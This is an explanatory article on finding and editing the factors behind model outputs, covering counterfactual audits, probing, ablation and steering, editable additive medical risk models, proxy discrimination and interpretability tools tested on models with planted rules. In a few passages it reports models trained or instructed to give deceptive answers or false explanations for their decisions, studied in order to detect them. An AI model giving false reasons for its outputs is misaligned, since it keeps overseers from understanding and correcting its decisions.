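# Controlling which considerations a model uses by finding and editing the factors behind its outputs

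## What it means for a model to use a consideration, and how one can be removed

Machine-learning models learn rules from examples, and these are not always the rules their makers intended. A model trained on past hiring decisions may respond to an applicant's sex, and an image classifier may respond to the background of a photograph instead of the animal in it. A consideration is a fact about an input or a situation that can change what the model outputs. Researchers have developed methods for finding which considerations drive a model's output and for removing, weakening or strengthening their influence.

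Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. An auditor submits each of 100 résumés twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model recommends interviews for 60 of the résumés with men's names and 52 of those with women's names. Since the two versions of each résumé differ only in the name, the name changes the interview rate by 8 percentage points.

A model uses a consideration if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. If two versions of a résumé differ only in the name and the model's output changes, the model uses the name. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and an auditor can compare the outputs without examining the model's inner workings.

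The 8 points are an average, so they don't show how many applicants were affected. The same totals could result from eight applicants losing an interview, or from twenty losing one and twelve others gaining one, which affects four times as many people. A name also carries information about age, ethnicity and class, so whether the 8 points measure an effect of sex depends on how well the auditor matched the names on these traits.

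### Information that is present and unused

A model encodes a consideration if someone can read it from the numbers inside the model, but a model can encode a consideration without using it. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three whole numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It then outputs a copy of the second value. Given 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The first value encodes i + j exactly, but overwriting the 5 with 500 leaves the output at 9, because the network doesn't use the first value to produce its output.

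The third value is also idle, although k itself affects the output. Changing k from 4 to 7 raises the output to 12, because k also enters the middle sum. Erasing k from the third position would therefore remove only a copy that the output doesn't depend on.

Trained networks also carry information that their training did not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal numbers. Across four model designs, the probe recovered tense 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on models trained with mixed tenses scored almost the same. Much of the information came from the ready-made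 word vectors the models started with; when models started with random vectors, the probe recovered tense 60 to 63% of the time. The experiment shows that training did not require tense, which is slightly weaker than showing that the finished models ignore it.

The distinction between encoding a consideration and using it matters in medicine. One common check takes a network trained to detect disease, freezes it, and trains a new final layer to predict the patient's race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that success on this check cannot show that the network uses race. In their example, two numbers describe each coloured shape. The sum of the numbers determines the colour, and their difference determines the shape. A new final layer can read shape perfectly from the numbers that the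 colour classifier relies on, even though shape has no effect on the classifier's answer. But *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* recovered age, race and sex from disease classifiers across several kinds of medical image, and links this encoding to fairness gaps between groups of patients. Together, these findings suggest that encoding is a reason to test for use.

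A model can use a consideration even when a probe fails to detect it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that the parts representing the objects in the middle layers influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the probe could easily read the count from those parts, but they had no influence on the answer.

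### Activations and directions

A network is made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they differ from input to input.

A consideration often has no single activation to itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes single units that respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines through the space of activations.

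Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 2) for résumés with men's names and (3, 2) for résumés with women's names. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0). Moving along this direction changes what the layer represents about the name without changing the second activation. In a real network, the direction usually involves thousands of activations at once, but the arithmetic is the same.

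To ablate a direction is to take it out of the computation. If h is the list of activations and w the direction, the edited list is

h − (h·w / w·w) w

where h·w means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In the toy layer both averages become (0, 2), so the averages no longer tell the two kinds of résumé apart. An engineer may prefer to set the first number to its overall average, 4, because later layers normally receive values near 4 and may never receive a 0. Concept erasure has a stricter goal: to change the activations so that no predictor of a chosen class, such as all linear ones, can recover the concept.

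*Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned ablation into a test of whether a model uses a property. The test removes the property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A large change is evidence that the model was using the property, provided the removal did not damage something else. If the behaviour does not change, the model may still have been using the property. As Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy of it or reach the same answer in another way.

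### The effect of an internal part

The auditor's swap also works inside the network. Let x be the input, a some internal part, and m a number that summarises the output, such as the score for "interview". Then

effect of a = m(x, with a set to another value) − m(x)

Everything upstream of the part runs as usual, the engineer overwrites the one value, and the rest of the computation continues from there. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate the formula with grammar. The input is "The teacher", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". They replace the value of one internal unit with the value it takes for "The teachers". If m was −3 and becomes −1, the effect is +2, and the unit helps to decide the verb. With zero as the new value, the same formula gives the effect of an ablation. (Some authors, Barez and colleagues among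 them, subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.)

A large model has far too many parts to overwrite one at a time. Attribution assigns each part a score for how much it contributed to a given output. A common form estimates the formula by multiplying the rate at which m responds to a tiny change in the part by the size of the intended change. A rate of 0.5 and a change of 4 give an estimate of 2. Estimating this for every part takes only two runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes all the rates together. The method assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in the part, and it often doesn't. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most parts of their small language model but too low in the earliest layers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends treating high attribution scores as a shortlist to check by real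 interventions, which seems right.

### Features, ablation and steering

A direction computed from two averages requires someone to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops that requirement. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum:

activations = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a direction, or feature, from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training pushes the SAE to keep the error small and nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few terms of the sum are active at a time. People guess at a feature's label by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which might be women's names or legal language. The error term also matters, because it still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation when Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with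 64 entries for every activation.

Ablating a feature means setting its strength f to zero, which subtracts fv from the activations. Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction or feature. In the toy layer, adding (2, 0) to the women's average of (3, 2) gives the men's average of (5, 2). Zhao notes that if a behaviour disappears under ablation, the feature was necessary for it on those inputs, whereas if the behaviour appears under steering, the feature was enough to produce it in that context. Either edit can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal running, and we may learn little about the model's ordinary behaviour from what it does there.

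In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe reads with the features a model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then ranked its SAE features by how heavily a truth probe draws on them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. An engineer who chose features by the probe's ranking would therefore have edited mostly features with little influence on the answer.

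Of the 800 answers, 86 flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way, and accuracy did not rise. Removing the features took away support for the answer "True" without making the model truthful. This result comes from one model and one task, and the size of the gap probably varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that directions for a term's parent in a hierarchy were readable in all four models it studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, they gave only weak control over word predictions.

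### Where an edit can go

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sorts interventions by what they alter. Its categories, plus one for simple models that people can read directly, give five main places to intervene.

- An employer can edit the inputs, for example by deleting the name before the résumé reaches the model.
- If the model is a sum of readable terms, such as points for age plus points for blood pressure, its owner can change or delete a term.
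- Engineers can edit the activations while the model runs, by ablating or steering a direction or feature.
- They can also rewrite the weights, so that every later run carries the change.
- Developers can change the training signal, meaning the examples or rewards from which the model learns, so that relying on the consideration no longer pays.

The available methods depend on a person's access to the model. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's website can edit only the inputs. Input edits also fail most easily, because the rest of a résumé may contain proxies, which are permitted details, such as a college name, that carry the excluded information.

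### Three aims that go by the name of fairness

Someone who asks for a hiring model that is fair to both sexes could want any of three things, and an edit that achieves one may not achieve the others.

The first aim is that the model does not use the attribute, meaning that sex has no influence on any score it produces. The second is that each applicant receives the same decision when only the attribute changes. The first implies the second, but not the reverse. Suppose the cut-off for an interview is 0.70 and one applicant scores 0.81 with a man's name and 0.74 with a woman's. The applicant gets the interview either way, but the model is still using the name, which could keep another applicant from getting the job. Equal totals don't guarantee the second aim, because even if 60 applicants get interviews under each set of names, changing the names can make five people lose an interview and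 five others gain one.

The third aim is equal outcomes across groups, such as equal interview rates or equal error rates. Ignoring the attribute does not guarantee this. Suppose a model uses only years of experience and recommends everyone with at least five. If 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants have at least five years, it recommends 60 men and 40 women, even though changing an applicant's sex on the form would not change the model's recommendation. To equalise the rates, the employer might have to set a different cut-off for each sex, which would require using the attribute.

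The same problem appears in real chest X-ray data. Glocker and colleagues studied models that receive a scan but no entry for race. They set one cut-off for everyone so that 20% of all patients with an abnormality would wrongly get the result "no finding". Among Black patients, the rate was 23% in one dataset and 25% in another. When the researchers resampled the test patients to balance race, age and how common the disease was, these rates fell to 20% and 21%, so much of the gap came from differences in who was in each group. For fluid around the lungs, some of the gap remained after the same correction. Leaving out the entry for race therefore did not guarantee equal error rates, though these results don't prove that the models ignored race, which other networks can read from such scans.

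Sometimes the designer wants a consideration to have more influence. For example, an employer may want the model to take into account that an applicant's two-year employment gap was due to a disability, instead of marking the gap down. The counterfactual pair is then the same résumé with and without the explanation, and the edit succeeds if adding the explanation changes the output in the intended way. A rule that strips out every mention of disability would prevent this accommodation.

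### Four questions for every edit

The same four questions apply to any edit, whatever its aim or location. Did the researchers find the right factor? Did its influence fall (or rise, if they meant to add it)? What else changed? Did the edit still work on new inputs? The last two match items on the checklist that Orgad and colleagues propose for this kind of research: effects should be targeted and leave other capabilities intact, and results should generalise across settings.

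If an engineer ablates a direction for women's names in the hiring model and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 1, that answers the second question but leaves the rest open. If the model now recommends 31 and 30 interviews instead of 60 and 52, the edit has also cut interviews for both groups, which is an off-target effect. If removing a random direction of the same size closes the gap just as well, the engineer has little reason to think the chosen direction was the right one. And if every résumé used to find the direction had an English name, the 8-point gap may return on résumés with Polish or Korean names.

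## A pneumonia risk model whose terms can be read and edited

In the mid-1990s, US researchers compared machine-learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Another method produced readable rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients with pneumonia.

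The rule matched the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide admissions would have sent home asthmatic patients whose predicted risk was low only because earlier asthmatic patients had received intensive care.

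The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by deleting the asthma input and retraining, but they had no way to check what else the networks had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

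Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2017) points out in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients usually get.

### A sum of curves

A single weight can only draw a straight line. It cannot represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

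score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a constant, each x is an input such as age or heart rate, and each f is a curve that shows how many points its input adds to the score at each value. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability, so a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, close to the average in the pneumonia data.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the pneumonia model in which having asthma contributes −0.2 to a patient's score. For a patient who would otherwise score −2.2, this lowers the score to −2.4 and the predicted risk from 10% to 8.3%. Setting the contribution to 0 restores the 10%. A doctor who believes asthma raises the risk could set it to +0.2, which gives 12%.

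Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on 14,199 patients with 46 inputs. They added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. The usual accuracy measure for such models is the AUC, the chance that a patient who died gets a higher score than one who survived. On this dataset, the readable model with pairs was at least as accurate as the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a method that combines hundreds of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

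The plots clearly showed the asthma pattern and several others. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also got faster or more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had known to look for these patterns. The repair the researchers had in mind for the neural networks would have left them in place.

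Caruana and colleagues also shifted each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Deleting a curve therefore does not change the average score.

### Redrawing a curve

GAM Changer is a browser tool for editing these curves without writing code. A doctor opens the curve for one input and selects a stretch of it. The doctor can then drag the stretch up or down, level it with its neighbour, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise steadily, or delete its effect. One panel recalculates accuracy after each edit, for all patients or only for those the edit affects. Another shows which other traits the affected patients share. The tool records every edit, with a note of the reason, and can undo it.

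Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, used the tool with physicians on the pneumonia model. The predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to the level of patients 30 years younger. Few patients were that old, and the physicians feared that the model would keep these patients from getting care, so the team raised the curve to match the ages just below 100. The panel showed that the 28 affected patients were disproportionately women. The team also smoothed a jump of 4.89 percentage points in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87, and set the asthma effect to zero. They call the asthma edit conservative because the true effect is probably above zero.

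The same team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, using records of 26,564 patients. The risk curve for breathing rate had small dips above the normal range. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the dips, but also a plateau that the physician wanted to keep, because many children with moderately fast breathing have asthma or bronchiolitis and do not need treatment for sepsis. Forcing the curve never to fall as breathing rate increased removed the dips and kept most of the plateau.

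### Accuracy and judgement after the edits

Levelling the age curve lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. Those 5,000 patients came from the model's training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the edit would affect accuracy on new patients.

Accuracy on old records is the wrong test of the asthma edit because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care. A model that correctly predicted their risk without that care should fit the records worse. A direct test would require withholding care from asthmatic patients, which would be unethical, so the case for the edit rests on medical knowledge.

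The most informative test of accuracy comes from a hospital in Münster, Germany. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an additive model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed its 85 terms in four hours. They found problems in 33 and removed 18, including all five terms for pairs of inputs, which they could not interpret.

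On the most recent patients, whom the researchers had held back from training, the AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. Most of that gain probably came from dropping the pairs, because the model had scored 0.681 before the researchers added them. On a second measure, better suited to rare outcomes, the final model scored 0.119 and the earlier model without pairs scored 0.130, a difference well within the margin of error. Removing 13 single-input curves therefore had no clear effect on accuracy.

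Five of those curves concerned a blood-clotting test. The physicians noticed that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting, so what the model had learned from older results would not apply to future patients. The team also tested the approach on records from a Boston hospital, where it was about as accurate as a more complex model. But they retrained the model on the Boston data first, so the test shows that the chosen inputs are useful elsewhere, but not whether the Münster edits would be.

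The team found it hard to decide which curves to remove. Most had some flaw, and the physicians caught themselves inventing explanations for odd shapes. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different curves.

Wang and colleagues saw similar disagreement among seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer and rated it 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use. In a model of loan repayment, applicants with almost no debt scored lower than those with a little. Five participants thought this pattern made sense, perhaps because people without debt have less experience of repaying it. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another of the five refused to raise them without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

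One safeguard is to choose the edits using one set of data and test them on another. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) does this for an additive model that finds the tops of severe storms in satellite images. The paper uses summer images from 2021 and 2022 to train the model, images from 2023 to decide on edits, and images from 2024 for the final test.

### When two inputs carry the same information

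Editing one curve assumes that the curve captures the whole effect of its input. If two inputs are closely related, the training data may not determine how to divide an effect between them. Caruana gives an extreme example in which the same input appears twice and its true effect is 10. Weights of 10 and 0 fit the data perfectly, but so do 5 and 5, or 100 and −90. Deleting the first copy would remove the whole effect in the first model and half of it in the second. In the third, it would leave a weight of −90.

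In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated data in which three inputs directly affected the outcome. They then fitted a second model in which a related input with no direct effect replaced one of the three. The average prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, although the second model gives a false picture of which inputs directly affect the outcome. A 2023 method adds a training penalty when the curves for two inputs rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalised curves were less correlated but still depended on each other in ways that correlation does not measure. They suggest showing experts several models that fit about equally well.

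Pair terms create a similar difficulty. The model can represent the effect of asthma in the asthma curve, in a heat map for asthma and age, or partly in both. Deleting the curve removes the whole effect only if no pair term also contains asthma.

*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to calculate the uncertainty of each curve without retraining the model many times. This could help a doctor decide whether the jump at age 87 is real or noise. The method would not have caught the asthma pattern, which was real but reflected treatment.

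### Deleting an input or neutralising it

Related inputs matter most when an employer wants to exclude something like sex or race. If the employer deletes that input before training, the model may use a related one as a proxy.

Suppose past managers scored 200 applicants, half of whom belong to group g. Each score equals the applicant's merit, minus 2 points for members of g. Members and non-members have the same average merit. Postcode, z, matches group membership in 90% of cases, so 90 of the 100 members and 10 of the 100 non-members live in postcode 1. Postcode has no effect of its own on the score and is unrelated to merit.

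If the employer deletes g and fits a model to merit and postcode, the model can only learn the average penalty in each postcode. In postcode 1, 90 of 100 people lost 2 points, an average of 1.8. In postcode 0, 10 of 100 did, an average of 0.2. The coefficient of z is the difference, −1.6, and the model becomes

score = merit − 0.2 − 1.6z

| Applicants | Number | Penalty in past scores | Penalty in the new model |
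|---|---|---|---|
| Members of g, postcode 1 | 90 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Members of g, postcode 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Non-members, postcode 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Non-members, postcode 0 | 90 | 0 | 0.2 |

Members now lose (90 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2)/100 = 1.64 points on average, and non-members lose (10 × 1.8 + 90 × 0.2)/100 = 0.36. The gap is 1.28, so deleting g removed only 36% of the original 2 points. The deletion also harmed the ten non-members who live in postcode 1, who now lose 1.8 points each. A test that changes only g on the application form would find no effect, because g is no longer an input to the model.

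The alternative is to keep g during training and neutralise it afterwards. Within each group, postcode makes no difference to past scores, so a model that can see g learns

score = merit − 2g + 0z

The employer then sets g to 0 for everyone, whatever their group, so each score equals merit and the gap is zero. Setting g to 0.5 for everyone would also leave no gap, but it would lower all scores by 1.

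Caruana recommends this order because deleting a troublesome input before training hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) proposes a version for models in general, which trains with the protected attribute and then averages each person's prediction over all the attribute's values, weighted by how common each value is. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), Pope and Sydnor proposed a method to remove proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning the disputed inputs would.

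Deleting the proxy can even increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two inputs together revealed a person's group. Deleting one of them and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

### When neutralising fails

The example relies on convenient assumptions. Suppose past managers also took half a point off anyone from postcode 1, whatever their group. The model learns a coefficient of −0.5 for postcode, and neutralising g leaves it in place. Since 90% of members and 10% of non-members live there, an average gap of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 points remains between the groups. The employer has to decide whether the half-point deduction reflects something relevant to the job or another prejudice.

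If recorded merit is 1 point lower on average among members of g, neutralising g still leaves a gap of 1 point. The gap may reflect a real difference or a biased measure of merit. But if members are half a point weaker on a relevant skill that no input records, the model learns a coefficient of −2.5 for g, and neutralising g removes that real difference along with the prejudice.

The method also needs people whose group and postcode do not match. The example has 20 of them, and their data show that g matters and postcode does not. If postcode matched g in every case, the model could put the whole penalty on postcode, and neutralising g would change nothing. If nobody recorded g, the employer could not fit the model.

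### Using the attribute in training

US law complicates the second method. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, notes that constitutional law forbids governments from expressly basing certain benefits and burdens on race, but that the legal status of proxies such as language or place of residence is disputed. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test results, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

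A model that uses an applicant's race to score them is hard to reconcile with these rules. A neutralised model is easier to defend, because it assigns everyone the same value of g and so doesn't require anyone's group as an input. But its other coefficients still depend on g having been in the training data, and it seems unsettled whether that counts as using race.

Xiang, in the *Tennessee Law Review*, argues that technical methods for correcting bias require protected attributes or proxies for them. Using these fits the view that discrimination law exists to stop groups from being subordinated, but is hard to reconcile with the view that it forbids classifying people by group at all. Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, suggest that lawmakers could require firms to collect data on protected groups and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted inputs. Firms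 would then have a legal duty to use something close to the second method, which is currently a legal risk.

### An audit of two public datasets

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applied the second method to real US census records from the Adult dataset. Barach trained a logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 and treated a positive prediction as advancing a job applicant. The model's inputs were education, weekly hours, type of employment, sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over. The audit scores each person twice, once as recorded and once with sex, race and age group set to common values, and flags the decision if it changes.

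A standard summary of the gap between groups is the disparate impact ratio:

ratio = share of the disadvantaged group that advances / share of the privileged group that advances

Equal rates give a ratio of 1. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a failure. The model's ratio for sex was 0.078. Barach's figures imply that about 18% of men and 1.4% of women advanced. In the records, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36, so the model made the gap much wider.

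Replacing every flagged decision with its neutral version raised the ratio for sex to 0.449 and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582. Both are still below 0.80. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs such as education and hours, which correlate with sex and race. This is the case in which recorded merit differs between groups, and the ratio cannot show whether hours worked is a fair criterion.

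Much of the improvement came from rejecting people who had previously advanced. The audit changed 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.90% were rejections that became advances. The other 7.1% must have been advances that became rejections, which cuts the share of people advancing from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Barach describes the common values as those of the privileged group, yet neutralising lowered the average man's score by about 7.5 points. This suggests that at least some of the common values were closer to the overall average. In the postcode example, setting g to 0.5 instead of 0 lowers every score by a point without changing anyone's rank. An employer that kept the same cut-off would then reject more people, and would need to lower it to keep the number of interviews the same.

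The second dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants, and the favourable outcome is a low predicted risk of reoffending. Neutralising race changed 2.7% of decisions, nearly all in the defendant's favour, and raised the ratio for Black compared with white defendants from 0.645 to 0.703. Most of the gap remained, because the model still used age, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Barach built both models for the study, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in a commercial hiring system.

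## Finding the deciding factors in language models with planted rules

A language model has nothing like the pneumonia model's curve for asthma, which a doctor can look at. Its input is ordinary text describing a patient or an applicant, and billions of weights may contribute to every answer. Researchers have built many tools for finding which facts in the text decided the answer, but they usually can't check the results because nobody knows the model's real rule.

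In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 language models to follow randomly generated rules. They then tested which tools helped an evaluator work out the rules.

### The planted rules

Each model answers yes or no about a case with ten named fields. In one scenario it decides whether to buy a car, and the fields include price, colour and condition. The other two scenarios concern choosing a film and violating a safety policy. The planted rule is a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next test. A tree of depth 1 tests one field, such as whether the car is used, and a tree of depth 4 tests four. The remaining fields don't affect the correct answer.

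The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples each. They kept a copy only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new cases. They trained a third of the models to give only the answer, a third to add a true reason, and the rest to add a false reason taken from a second tree with entirely different fields.

An evaluator sees a model's decisions on ten random cases and predicts its decisions on 90 others. Two larger language models act as the evaluator. GPT-5.1 writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also receives either one tool's output for the same ten cases or the model's own explanations.

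The paper illustrates the design with a case about oversight. An unauthorised user with a trust score of 22 out of 100 makes a request that scores 85 for complexity and 90 for risk, while oversight is low and logging is off. The planted rule tests only oversight, logging and risk, and the model answers "yes" when asked whether there is a policy violation. A model with truthful training also cites the low oversight, disabled logging and risk above 70. A model with false training gives the same answer but cites the unauthorised user, complexity above 80 and trust below 50.

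All three false reasons accurately describe the case, so reading the explanation would not show that they didn't determine the answer. Counterfactual pairs could show this, because changing only the user's authorisation should not change the answer, whereas changing the level of oversight could. But Pando's evaluator cannot choose its cases, so its task is harder than that of an auditor who can submit new ones.

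### Separating internal evidence from better questions

The three kinds of explanation address a problem that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. Suppose an auditor uses a tool that reads activations and discovers that a model responds to the level of oversight. If the auditor could have learned this by asking the model, the discovery is poor evidence that the tool is useful. The paper proves a limit on how much any tool can add:

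gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

The gain is the increase in the best achievable accuracy when the evaluator also gets the tool's output. I is the information, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that this output carries about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the evaluator knows from the ten decisions, the explanation and the case itself. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If a true explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

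### Gradient attribution

The simplest tool that helped was gradient attribution. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then outputs a score for every possible next token. Let Δ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". One backward pass through the network computes how fast Δ changes as each number in each embedding changes.

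The tool then turns these rates into one score per field. A token's score is the square root of the sum of its squared rates, so a token with rates of 3 and 4 scores √(3² + 4²) = 5. A field's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a price with two tokens that score 5 and 1.5 scores 6.5. The evaluator sees the scores for each of the ten cases and their averages.

These scores partly depend on the field itself. Across the car models, price averaged 46 when the rule ignored it, while colour averaged 26 when the rule used it. One reason may be that a price usually takes more tokens than a colour. An auditor who ranked the fields by score could therefore choose price even when the rule ignored it and used colour.

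### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed relevance patching (RelP) as a more accurate version of the usual attribution estimate, which multiplies a rate of response by the size of the intended change. RelP replaces the rate with a coefficient computed from a modified backward pass that treats some quantities inside each layer as constants.

One of these quantities is the divisor in a normalising layer, which divides a list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size. If every number grows by 10%, so does the divisor, and the output stays the same. Multiplying each number by its rate and adding the results therefore gives zero, as if the list had contributed nothing. Holding the divisor constant makes the contributions add up to the layer's output.

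Multiplication causes the opposite error. Suppose a layer multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The output changes 3 times as fast as the first number and 2 times as fast as the second, so the contributions are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12, twice the actual output. RelP halves each contribution. It also holds constant the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with the effects of swapping internal values between two sentences. They used 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to work out who received an object. In the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for the usual estimate and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for the parts that move information between tokens. RelP requires no more computation than the usual estimate,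 but someone has to choose suitable rules for each model design.

Pando uses only RelP's altered backward pass, without a second input, and scores tokens by the length of their lists as before. This fixes the ranking problem in the car example, where an irrelevant price averages 7.3 and a decisive colour 10.0. The scores can still be close in individual cases. When a model whose only rule was to buy used cars was given a used BMW, condition scored 7.85 and price 6.82.

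### How much the tools helped

Zhong and colleagues measured how many of the 90 decisions the evaluator predicted correctly, and whether its rule named the right fields. For the second measure they used F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct (precision) with the share of correct fields that the evaluator named (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true fields are oversight, logging and risk, and the evaluator names oversight and authorisation, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 40%.

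| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanations | Field F1, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Asking the model why | 76.4% | 65.7% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 73.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 63.2% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
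| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The column headings refer to how the researchers trained the models. Only the evaluator in the second row received explanations. The accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 2 points. Circuit tracing tries to map how features in one layer affect features in later layers and the answer.

Asking the models for their reasons worked best when they had learned to explain themselves truthfully, but did slightly worse than having no extra evidence when they had learned to give false reasons. Relevance patching gave similar results in all three groups. The SAE and circuit tools did about as well as using no tool.

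Relevance patching improved F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7, because knowing which fields a rule uses is not enough to know the rule. A tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, which may use different thresholds, and ten cases are too few to determine them all. At that depth, accuracy was 60.8% with relevance patching and 57.2% without it. With relevance patching, 81% of the fields the evaluator named were correct, but it named only 46% of the deciding fields, so someone who used the results to choose what to remove would have missed more than half of them.

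Part of the accuracy gain doesn't require looking inside the model. The researchers also wrote an ordinary program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that match the ten decisions and combines their votes. It scored 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false explanations, where relevance patching scored almost the same. The program has an advantage because it was designed for rules that are trees. It was less good at naming fields, with an F1 of 68.0% for models without explanations, so the internal evidence seems most valuable for naming fields.

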